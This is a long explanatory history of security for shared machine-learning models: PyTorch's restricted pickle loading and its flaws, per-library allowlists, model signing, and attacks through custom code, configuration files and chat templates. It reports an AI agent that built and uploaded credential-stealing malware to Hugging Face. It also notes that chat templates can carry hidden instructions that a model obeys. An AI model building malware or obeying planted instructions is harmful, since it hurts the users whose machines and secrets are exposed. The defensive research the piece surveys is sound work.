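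A short allowlist is not enough by itself, since Slaviero bypassed a loader in 2011 that permitted only four functions. One way to bypass such a loader is to start from a permitted object and look up its parts, one after another, until reaching a dangerous function. Kellas and colleagues explain that PyTorch's restricted loader does not allow these lookups, so an attacker would have to search the permitted functions by hand for something useful.

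### From option to default

For more than two years, the restricted mode protected only people who turned it on. They could turn it on for a single load call or, with a setting outside the program, for every load call the program made.

In version 2.4, which PyTorch (2024) announced on 24 July, the developers began preparing other users for restricted loading by default. According to the release notes, PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.4.0*, a program that called `torch.load` without specifying `weights_only` now produced a warning. The developers explained in the warning (PyTorch, *Add warning for weights_only*) that a malicious pickle could run code and that a future release would change the default.

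Some people who saw the warning could do little about it. In *About Whisper open source and "weights_only=False"*, a user of OpenAI's speech recognition software was concerned because the warning appeared with every installation, but the call to `torch.load` was in Whisper's own code. Library developers could remove the warning by setting `weights_only` explicitly, as the maintainers of DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, did throughout their code in *Add explicit parameters for torch.load*. Either value removes the warning, but `False` also keeps the old behaviour after the default changes, so the warning probably led some developers to opt out of the new default in advance.

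On 4 November 2024, the developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that PyTorch's nightly builds, trial versions released between official ones, now restricted loading by default. The official version 2.6 followed on 29 January 2025, when PyTorch (2025) called the new default an "important security improvement" that would break compatibility with existing programs. Kellas and colleagues date version 2.6 to November 2024, apparently because of the nightly builds.

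The restricted mode took 27 months to become the default. Two releases carried the warning before the change, much as one participant had proposed for NumPy's change of default in 2019.

### The ByteDance case

In the announcement, mikaylagawarecki explained the change by citing the general danger of pickle and a recent incident at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. According to the post, an intern had attacked model training on a large cluster by putting malicious code into checkpoints, "among other things". In 2021, critics of pickle had been unable to point to a victim of malicious model files. ByteDance was one if the post is right, but the public evidence supports only part of its account.

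In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). The company called rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars and 8,000 affected graphics cards "seriously exaggerated", and denied any effect on its commercial projects or its large models.

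The published account closest to the PyTorch developer's version comes from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. According to Wu (2024), Jiemian reported that the intern was frustrated with how the team allocated resources and used a vulnerability in Hugging Face to put destructive code into the company's shared models. A malicious pickle would fit that description, but ByteDance did not mention checkpoints or Hugging Face in the statements that Wu and Rogelberg report.

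ByteDance then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. On 25 November 2024, a Beijing court agreed to hear the case, according to Xu (2024) in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*. Mo and Goh (2024) cite a Chinese legal newspaper's account of an internal ByteDance memo alleging "code manipulation and unauthorized modifications". The former intern did not immediately respond to their emails. The dismissal is well established, but the use of malicious checkpoints remains an allegation.

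The new default of restricted loading could have stopped code hidden in a checkpoint that colleagues opened with PyTorch, but not an insider who edited the training programs.

PyTorch's developers had announced the plan to change the default in July, three months before the story became public, so the incident also cannot have prompted it. At most, the incident helped them justify the change to users whose programs were about to break.

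### What stopped loading

Ordinary state dicts loaded as before. Whole model objects, which PyTorch's developers had advised people not to save, now failed to load. Files containing NumPy arrays or custom array types loaded only after the user approved the classes and functions they used.

When a file fails to load, PyTorch's error message suggests either setting `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed", or approving the names that PyTorch blocked. It includes a warning to do either only for files from a trusted source. Setting one option to `False` is much easier than working out what an unfamiliar function does, so many users in a hurry probably do that. PyTorch's manual recommends `False` for old files that hold a whole model object.

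PyTorch's developers also provided two settings for people who cannot edit the program that loads the file. One forces the restricted mode on every call, even a call that specifies `False`. The other restores unrestricted loading only for calls that specify neither `True` nor `False`.

Kellas and colleagues estimated how many popular models the restriction affects. They took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories from their census of Hugging Face and used Fickling to list the functions and classes that each pickle references, without loading it. They could not download or analyse 74 repositories. Of the other 1,426 repositories, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that needed a function or class outside PyTorch's default allowlist. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

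Only 36 functions and classes caused all these rejections, and many came from NumPy and transformers. PyTorch's developers could therefore reduce the problem considerably by approving a few more of them, provided they are harmless. The 15.4% may also overstate the inconvenience, because a repository counted if any of its models failed the check. Some of the 219 repositories may also contain a model that loads normally.

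The developers of affected libraries had to change how they saved models or turn the restriction off. Flair, a library for analysing text, turned it off. Its model `ner-english-fast`, which picks out names in English text and has had over a million downloads, uses functions that are not on PyTorch's allowlist, so flair's load function disables the restricted mode. Someone who follows the instructions on the model's page therefore loads an unrestricted pickle without having chosen to, even with the latest version of PyTorch. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. To confirm that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues read its operations and then flair's source code, which few users would do.

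Lightning AI, whose library organises PyTorch training programs, adopted PyTorch's restricted default in 2025. On 28 November, two projects that use the library, one of them at the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF, also responded by setting `weights_only=False`, which allows unrestricted loading. This is a small risk for a team that loads only its own checkpoints. The maintainers of PyG, a library for data about networks, instead began to phase out their load function's automatic fallback to unrestricted loading and to require programmers to choose explicitly.

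### Libraries that call pickle directly

PyTorch's restriction covers only files that a program opens with `torch.load`. In a 2024 Black Hat Asia talk, *How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, Peng Zhou examined libraries that call Python's pickle module directly.

Zhou reviewed 33 libraries that work with Hugging Face and found 58 calls that could load a file under an attacker's control. The talk's summary places them in 15 libraries, but its itemised list shows unsafe calls in 12. NVIDIA's NeMo had the most, with 24, and transformers had 11. Six of the 58 were open to attack when users followed Hugging Face's official instructions, and three of those were in transformers.

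In one demonstration, Zhou's repository contained a settings file that pointed to a pickle in a different repository. When the victim loaded the model in the usual way, transformers fetched the pickle and ran it. Hugging Face's scanner showed no alert on the repository the victim had chosen, because the malicious file was in the other one. Zhou attacked stable-baselines3, a library for training agents by trial and error, by encoding a pickle as text inside a JSON file, where the scanner did not detect it.

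Zhou also wrote code that spread itself by uploading a copy of the malicious repository to the victim's Hugging Face account, where other people might download it. Zhou showed this with a test account. Such an attack would undermine the usual advice to load models only from trusted publishers, because a trusted publisher could pass on the code without knowing.

Zhou advised library maintainers to avoid these calls or add an allowlist, and urged Hugging Face to review libraries before integrating them. The talk took place before PyTorch changed its default, but that change does not affect direct calls to pickle, so each library's maintainers have to fix their own.

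PyTorch's developers tightened a related default in March 2026. Models on PyTorch Hub come with Python code, and PyTorch previously downloaded and ran code from unfamiliar repositories after showing only a warning. Since version 2.11, the user has to confirm first, according to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*.

### Flaws in the restricted mode

On 18 April 2025 a security notice, the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), disclosed that a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. Ji'an Zhou, a different researcher from the Black Hat Asia speaker, found the flaw, CVE-2025-32434. It affects every version up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6, released eleven weeks before the notice, fixed it.

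The attack used TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model together with the program that runs it. PyTorch passed TorchScript files to a separate loader with more than 2,000 built-in operations, according to *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, Conference Intel's summary of a later conference talk. Two of these operations could read and write files. Researchers at Alibaba Cloud used them to run code through vLLM and transformers without having to bypass the restricted pickle machine.

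Ji'an Zhou next found a flaw, CVE-2026-24747, in the restricted machine itself. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the machine did not check that SETITEM was adding to a table or that an array's stated size matched the data in the file. An attacker could use either gap to corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. The auditors of Safetensors had found a similar problem with false array sizes in 2023. The new flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and PyTorch (2026) fixed it in version 2.10, released on 21 January.

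The protection a user has therefore depends on the version of PyTorch.

| PyTorch version | Restricted mode | TorchScript flaw | Memory flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 to 2.3 | Optional | Present | Present |
| 2.4 and 2.5 | Optional, with a warning | Present | Present |
| 2.6 to 2.9 | Default | Fixed | Present |
| 2.10 and later | Default | Fixed | Fixed |

In October 2025, between the two notices, PyTorch's developers added a description of the mode's limits to the manual. They wrote that the mode gives malicious code fewer opportunities to run, but does not stop a file from disabling a program, and that memory corruption "might still be possible".

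Many people cannot simply upgrade, because developers often pin their software to one version of a library in case a newer version breaks it. Conference Intel reports that such pins left users exposed long after the TorchScript fix. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who had to stay on that version described trying to transfer ten changes from version 2.6 and getting a series of errors. Someone replied that adapting the fix to such an old version made little sense, and that the flaw mattered only to people who loaded untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general". In 2021, PyTorch's maintainers had likewise left users to judge third-party models. In its *Community Notice*, Ultralytics, which makes image recognition software, recommended upgrading and told users who couldn't upgrade to evaluate the risk themselves.

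Software distributors can also take months to respond to a flaw. The CVE Program's entry for the TorchScript flaw, *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), lists a notice from Debian's long-term support team dated December 2025, more than seven months after the flaw became public. Debian also received a report that its PyTorch 2.6.0 package contained the memory flaw.

In January 2026, Hugging Face's *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution* corrected a `torch.load()` call in transformers that did not specify `weights_only`, although every other such call in the same file did. The default already protected users with PyTorch 2.6 or later, but a malicious checkpoint could have run code on the computers of users with versions 2.2 to 2.5. The repair blocks the simplest attack on those users, but they remain exposed to the TorchScript flaw until they upgrade PyTorch.

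### An allowlist for each library

PyTorch applies one default allowlist to every model, so flair's developers had to choose between loading their models and keeping the restriction. Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to avoid that choice by creating an allowlist for each library from its source code.

PickleBall starts with the class that represents a model in the library. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and then examines the types of that function's arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of object it contains. It repeats this for each new class it finds until none remain. This produces a list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For the flair library, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries, respectively.

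This analysis can miss things, because a Python program can add new kinds of data to an object while running. When a file names something that isn't on the list, PickleBall inserts a placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded this way, because the missing items were training records the models did not need.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, including two they built to evade scanners. A harmless model passed only if it gave the same output as it did without restrictions. They ran the same files through PyTorch's restricted mode, Protect AI's ModelScan and the tracer from the 2024 study by Casey's team.

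| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged, out of 84 | Harmless models accepted, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) |
| ModelScan | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) |
| Casey's tracer | 44 (52.4%) | 252 (100%) |

The scanners accepted more harmless models but missed attacks. Five of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed used functions absent from its denylist, and three fetched further code as they loaded. The tracer looked for signs such as network connections but ignored file reads and writes. By contrast, Ohayon and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in the PickleBall set. The two teams may have used different settings or counted ModelScan's warnings differently.

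PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's restricted mode came entirely from flair, PyAnnote (a library for audio) and two versions of the image recognition library YOLO. PyTorch rejected all 95 of their models, while PickleBall accepted 46. PickleBall accepted only 19 of the 63 YOLO models, mostly because the files referred to the same classes by inconsistent names. The researchers chose libraries with their own model classes, so PyTorch's rejection rate was much higher in this test (37.7%) than among popular pickle-only repositories (15.4%).

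The perfect score against malicious models also calls for some caution, because all of those models called functions that no library needs for loading a model, such as `eval`. An attacker who knew the allowlist might instead combine permitted functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or on PyTorch's restricted mode, but they could not rule one out.

PickleBall is fast enough for everyday use. It typically took 14 seconds to produce a library's allowlist and added less than a millisecond to loading a model. However, the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries so that their analysis software could read it properly. They propose that library maintainers generate a new allowlist for each release and distribute it with the library. This would protect users, but it is more work for maintainers than setting `weights_only=False`,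 which also makes their models load again.

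## 2022 to 2026: the slow start of model signing

A cryptographic signature can reveal that an intruder has replaced the publisher's weights, which a restricted loader cannot detect even when it stops the file from running code.

Stable tools for signing models came out in April 2025, and NVIDIA, IBM and Cohere now sign their models. But Hugging Face's documentation from September 2026 does not mention these signatures, and most people who download a model and want to check its signature still have to do it by hand.

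### Hashes, a manifest and a signature

Signing starts with a hash, the same kind of file fingerprint that Hugging Face sends to VirusTotal. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 hexadecimal digits for a file of any size, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how model signing works. A program hashes every file in the model and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest and puts the signature in the repository beside the model. Before loading the model, the downloader hashes the files again, compares the hashes with those in the manifest, and then checks the manifest's signature.

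A toy model has two text files. `weights.txt` holds the model's only weight, the digit 1, and `notes.txt` holds the word "hello". After the publisher signs the model, an intruder changes the weight to 2, which alters one byte. The table gives the first eight digits of each hash.

| File | Contents when signed | Hash in the manifest | Contents when downloaded | Hash of the download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
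| `weights.txt` | 1 | 6b86b273 | 2 | d4735e3a |
| `notes.txt` | hello | 2cf24dba | hello | 2cf24dba |

The hashes for `weights.txt` differ, so verification fails. The intruder could try to hide the change by writing the new hash into the manifest, but the signature prevents this.

To sign, the publisher needs a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. In RSA, a common signing method, both keys are numbers. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the manifest's hash is 4. The publisher raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The downloader raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and also divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the manifest's hash. If the intruder edits the manifest, its hash changes, say to 5, and no longer matches the 4 recovered from the signature.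 The intruder can't make a new signature without the private key. Anyone could work out a private key as small as 7, so real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits.

Red Hat tried this on a language model from IBM. Verification succeeded at first, but failed with the message "Signature mismatch" after the model's settings file was deleted. A strict check also fails if a file has been added, according to NVIDIA's instructions for agent skills. These skills are packages that extend what an AI agent can do, and NVIDIA signs them in the same format as its models.

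If publishers instead signed each file separately, someone could combine files from different versions of a model and every signature would still be valid.

### Signing with a key or a login

A publisher can sign models with the same private key for years, but has to keep it secret and, if someone steals it, replace it and tell everyone. The downloader has to get the matching public key from a source that an intruder could not have altered. Google doubts that the average developer wants to do this work.

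Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, lets publishers sign with an ordinary login instead. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for a model:

1. The publisher logs in through an existing account, for example with Google or GitHub, and receives a token that confirms the account's identity.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links a temporary public key to the account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
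3. The signing program signs the manifest with the matching private key, which nobody needs to keep afterwards.
4. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public transparency log. The publisher stores proof of the entry with the model.

The downloader now needs to know which account, rather than which key, should have signed the model, such as a company's email address. The log entry records when the publisher signed, so the signature can still be verified after the certificate expires.

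Anyone can read the log, so a company can watch it for signatures in its own name. The log won't stop a rogue employee from signing a model as the company, but it will keep a public record of the signature. It records signatures and not downloads, so it can't ensure that every user gets the same model, although Google claims it does. A publisher could sign two versions and send them to different people, but anyone who checked the log would find both signatures.

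### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled a certain key or account approved these exact files. It does not show that the signer is trustworthy or the contents are safe, just as signing the hello-world file would not make it safe.

An honest publisher can also sign a bad model without knowing it. Google writes that signing lets every user trust a model, as long as nobody has compromised the computers that trained it. If an intruder alters the training data or the weights before the publisher signs, verification still succeeds. The signature also does not show that the publisher trained the model as claimed. Showing that would take separate records of how the model was trained and which models it was built from.

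Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, says that a signature establishes "provenance, not intent" and points out that a downloader who checks only the signer will accept anything the publisher has ever signed. An intruder could therefore swap the current model for an older version with a known fault, or for a different model from the same publisher. Kliukovkin recommends checking the model's name and version as well as the signer.

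### Signed commits on Hugging Face

Hugging Face let publishers sign their changes before anyone had released a stable tool for signing whole models. Its repositories use Git, which records each change as a commit and lets people put any name on it. In *Signing commits with GPG*, Hugging Face invites readers to try this with Elon Musk's name.

A publisher can prove who made a commit by signing it with GPG, an encryption program that uses long-lived keys, and uploading the public key to Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024), the site checks the signature against that key and, if the signature is valid, puts a "Verified" badge beside the commit.

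Each signature covers one change, so a repository can contain both signed and unsigned changes. Downloaders also have to trust Hugging Face's badge, because the company does not publish its users' keys. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, someone who wanted to check signatures independently asked where to find the keys. The reply was that the feature did not exist and had no planned date.

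### Signing rates on four sites

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often publishers signed on Hugging Face and on three sites for ordinary software. The study covered projects with at least five versions, or five commits on Hugging Face, between 2015 and 2023. The table shows the results for 2023.

| Site | What publishers sign | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
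|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java software) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (programs packaged with everything they need to run) | Packaged programs | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python software) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, publishers had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and 296 of those signatures were valid, or roughly one for every 6,800 commits. Hugging Face declined to give the researchers its users' keys, so they counted a signature as valid only if the site marked it "Verified". The other signatures were not necessarily forgeries, since a publisher who signed correctly but never uploaded a key would have failed that test.

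These figures are for 2023, before the current signing tools existed, and there seems to be no newer count for Hugging Face. Signing is also uncommon in software generally, though less so. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) reports signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits in one collection of code.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also looked at why people sign. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, and no other site came close to its rate. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its rate fell. It dropped support for signatures altogether in May 2023. In September 2019, Docker Hub began showing more information about where packaged programs came from, and signing rose from early 2020. By 2023, however, its rate had fallen to 1.0%, below its average of 2.5% for the whole period.

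Better tools improved the quality of signatures but led few people to sign. Docker's own signing tool blocks uploads of faulty signatures, so the researchers, who could not test those signatures separately, counted 100% of them as valid. On Maven Central, more than 99% of signature failures in 2023 involved public keys, most often keys that were expired, missing or bad. Sigstore's temporary keys would probably avoid most of these failures.

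Publicised attacks made no clear difference to signing. After intruders broke into Docker Hub in April 2019, more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, yet signing there hardly changed in the following months. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest ever made through a software supplier, had no discernible effect on signing at any of the four sites, and neither did the US government's response, which included new guidance on software security. Earlier, an entry in a vulnerability catalogue had been enough to make NumPy's maintainers change a default, but only one small group had to make that decision, whereas every publisher has to decide separately to sign.

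People who had signed once tended to continue. Outside Maven Central, a project with one signed version was about 40 times as likely as an average project to have its next version signed. The researchers conclude that getting started is the main difficulty. The pattern could also arise because a few security-minded publishers sign everything.

Only one of the four sites requires signatures, and the sites also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the requirement caused the high signing rate. But it is hard to think of another explanation for a gap between 97% and 1%.

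### A library and a standard

On 4 April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of `model-signing`, a free program and Python library, through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It works with models of any format or size, and publishers can sign with Sigstore, a certificate or a plain pair of keys. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature every time someone uses it, including when a hub receives it, a company puts it into a product or someone trains it further.

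On 25 June 2025 the group published the signature format as a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that other programs could read and write the same files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single signature can cover the weights, settings and datasets. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model.

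NVIDIA had started before either release. Since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of AI software. Signed models have a badge on their pages. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* lists four steps for checking a model: install the `model-signing` tool, download the model and its signature, download NVIDIA's certificate, and run the verification command.

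The certificate comes from the same online service as the model. An intruder who controlled that whole service could replace both, and only people who already had the real certificate would notice. NVIDIA illustrates the badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature on that copy shows that NVIDIA published it, but not that Meta made the model.

### Signatures on Hugging Face in 2026

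Some publishers also put OMS signatures on models they host on Hugging Face. IBM began signing with version 4.0 of its Granite language models. In October 2025, Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on the site. Other publishers may sign too, since anyone can add a signature file without announcing it.

Hugging Face stores these files but does not appear to check them. In June 2026, the file list for IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* included the signature, `model.sig`, as an ordinary 11.1-kilobyte file and did not show whether it was valid. The "verified" label on the page applied to the latest commit, not to the signature. The page's ready-made code for loading the model with transformers had no step for checking the signature.

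To check a Granite model's signature, users have to follow separate instructions from IBM. They download the complete repository, install `model-signing` and run a command that specifies the signature file, IBM's email address, IBM's login service and two items to ignore. The instructions mention version 1.0.1 of the tool in one line and install version 1.1.1 in the next. IBM calls model signing experimental and aims it at "security-conscious users".

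Hugging Face has done more for kernels, small programs that carry out a model's heaviest calculations on a graphics card. A malicious kernel could do as much damage as a malicious pickle. Hugging Face's *🤗 Kernels* (2026) announced that developers could sign kernels through Sigstore. Users can check a signature with a command described in *kernels verify-signature*, but the software did not yet check signatures when it loaded a kernel, because the company wanted to test the feature further. By default, the software loads kernels only from organisations on a trusted list.

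### Why so few downloaders check

Publishers have little reason to sign models until downloaders check signatures, and downloaders gain nothing from signature-checking software while hardly any models are signed. Safetensors did not have this problem, because a publisher's files loaded faster even if no one else adopted the format.

Library maintainers cannot easily fix the slow adoption of model signing by changing a default. A loader that refused unsigned models would reject nearly everything on Hugging Face, but one that accepted them would give little protection, because an intruder who replaces a model can also delete its signature. A strict rule is practical for someone who uses models from only a few publishers. Their loader could, for example, refuse any Granite model without IBM's signature.

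Companies that run models on their own servers are the most likely to adopt such rules. Kliukovkin has proposed one for KServe, a widely used system for running models this way. In the proposed strict mode, KServe would refuse to start a model if its signature was wrong or missing, or if the check itself failed. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. Sigstore described a similar tool of its own in *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, but called it an early test version and warned that it checks only programs an administrator has labelled. Red Hat offers the tool to its customers as a preview.

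Another objection is that large models take too long to hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow for the largest models, some over a terabyte, if companies have to repeat it at every stage. Kliukovkin's measurements suggest that the delay depends mostly on when the hashing happens. Downloading a 140-gigabyte model took about 37 minutes. Hashing the file as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it afterwards added 53% because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. The test computer had a fairly slow disk, so the delay from hashing might be more noticeable on faster equipment. Kliukovkin did not time the signature check, which for Sigstore can involve contacting its servers.

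Many people also run a version of the model that the original publisher never signed. To fit a large model on a home computer, they download a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Quantizing changes almost every byte, so the original signature no longer applies. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but their signature does not show that they made it faithfully from the original.

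A downloader could check that a GGUF file came from the original model by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. They tested four repositories that disclosed more than most, and could not reproduce the commonly used four-bit files from the information on the model cards. After they supplied settings that the cards left out, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The main obstacle for recent models therefore seems to be poor records, which the people who convert the models could fix.

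Requiring publishers to sign files does not ensure that anyone checks the signatures. Schorlemmer and colleagues examined Maven Central files whose signing keys had since expired and found that publishers had signed 16.8% of them after the key expired, so those signatures were never valid. Downloaders would probably have caught many of these mistakes if they had routinely checked.

### Signing by the hub

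A hub could sign every upload automatically so that publishers would not have to. Google's security team tried this with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the prototype. Publishers upload models as usual, and Kaggle confirms the uploader's identity to Sigstore, gets a short-lived certificate, signs the model and stores the signature beside it. Kaggle then checks the signature and shows the result on the model's page. Downloaders can also check the signature themselves.

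Experience on GitHub suggests that signing models automatically would produce far more signatures than asking publishers to sign. GitHub automatically signs commits that people make through its website. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 33% of 869,437 commits, but on only 9.65% of those left after excluding commits made by bots or through the website. The excluded commits accounted for about 87% of all the valid signatures.

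Automatic signing is also weaker. Schorlemmer and colleagues point out that when a site signs on a publisher's behalf, users cannot detect changes the site makes before signing. If a thief logs in to a publisher's account and uploads an altered model, the hub will sign it in the publisher's name. Hugging Face designed its kernel signatures with such theft in mind. The developer signs through an approved process on GitHub, so a stolen Hugging Face password is not enough to sign a kernel. A hub's signature would still expose changes made after the upload, such as on a company's mirror, and an entry in the public log could alert the real publisher to the theft.

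Sigstore's developers also want to build signing into libraries such as PyTorch, so that models are signed automatically when saved. Publishers would get signatures without a separate step, much as they got Safetensors files when the transformers library changed its default. Models would already be signed when they were uploaded to the hub.

Hugging Face has some of what it would need for either approach. Since June 2026, publishers have been able to upload from automated systems on GitHub or GitLab that prove their identity without a stored password, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Sigstore can sign with the same kind of identity. In September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy the company, as Huang announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). NVIDIA already signs models in its own catalogue.

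Even if Hugging Face signed every model, a badge would help only people who visit a model's page. Most of the benefit would come from transformers and similar libraries checking signatures when they download models. These libraries could start rejecting unsigned models once nearly every model on the hub was signed.

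## 2024 to 2026: attacks that do not need pickle

Safetensors, pickle scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader all deal with the file that holds a model's weights. Attackers can use some of the other files in a repository to make a computer or a model do what they want. In 2026 researchers found malicious publishers using these files to mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers, copy passwords and give hidden instructions to AI agents.

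Most of these attacks worked only if the victim approved the publisher's code, ran a script or pasted in a command. The exceptions exploited flaws in Hugging Face's libraries that let a publisher's code run without the victim's approval.

| Part of a repository | Ordinary purpose | What an attacker can do with it | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python files | Define a network structure that the library lacks | Include harmful code | The user sets `trust_remote_code=True` |
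| Configuration file | Tells the library which code and settings to use | Point the library to harmful code | The same, unless the library has a flaw |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation in the form the model expects | Add instructions the user does not see | The model obeys, and a person or agent acts on its output |
| End of a GGUF file | None | Hide a program | Someone runs a command that extracts and starts it |

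### Python files that come with a model

The transformers library includes the code for common kinds of network, but a publisher who invents a new kind has to supply the code for it. The publisher puts Python files in the model's repository and names them in `config.json`. If the user sets `trust_remote_code` to True, transformers downloads the files and runs them with the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. The option is off by default.

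This custom code is separate from the weights, so even a model saved as Safetensors may need it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) use the language model DeepSeek-R1 as their example in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*. They found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). Publishers created fewer than a hundred such repositories a month in late 2022, but 4,898 in April 2025.

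Scanners designed for weight files are little help here because they look for malicious content inside saved models, not in ordinary Python programs. When run on the repositories, ClamAV, picklescan, ModelScan and a fourth tool flagged nothing in the code that runs when a model loads. A general code checker found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, but nearly four in five of its findings concerned a single low-risk programming habit.

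Siddiq and colleagues also read roughly 600 online discussions of the option and its PyTorch Hub equivalent. They found persistent confusion among developers about what running a publisher's code implies.

### A mining campaign and a careless AI agent

In October 2026 Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, published from seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of the language model Qwen2, according to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The attacker apparently targeted people who run models on GPU servers. If a user set `trust_remote_code`, the malicious program started before any weights loaded.

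The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of Linux and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face's automatic checks, including the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, missed the threat because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats. Pluto discovered the first wave of repositories through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account. Hugging Face removed the accounts involved, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

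By 28 October, the most popular repository had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Pluto warned that the download count was not the number of infected servers. But researchers also had direct evidence of harm, which they had lacked for most malicious pickles. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. Pluto also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

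ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that JFrog reported on 24 November. A new account had published a fake Llama model containing code that stole passwords and access keys. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run copied secrets from its own machine to Hugging Face, including its API key and database password. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

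The fake Llama model combined custom Python code with two malicious pickles and a chat template designed to run code. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickles by default, and transformers blocks the template attack by running templates in a sandbox. Neither protection stops the Python code once the user has set `trust_remote_code`. The same account published a second malicious model five hours after the first. It had no weights for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

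### Flaws that bypassed the user's choice

On 4 June 2026 Pluto disclosed a flaw in transformers that let a publisher's code run even when the user had set `trust_remote_code` to False. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) explains that an attacker only had to put something harmful in the configuration file, and an ordinary loading command would run it. The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026). It exposed even organisations that had followed Hugging Face's security advice. Choosing Safetensors would not have helped them, because the attack was in the configuration file and not in the weights.

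In July the security company Zafran described similar flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models. People install it about 200,000 times a day, according to Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*. The library checked for custom code in its download function but loaded that code elsewhere, according to the public record of one flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026). Loading a model without using that function, for example from a copy already on the computer, skipped the check.

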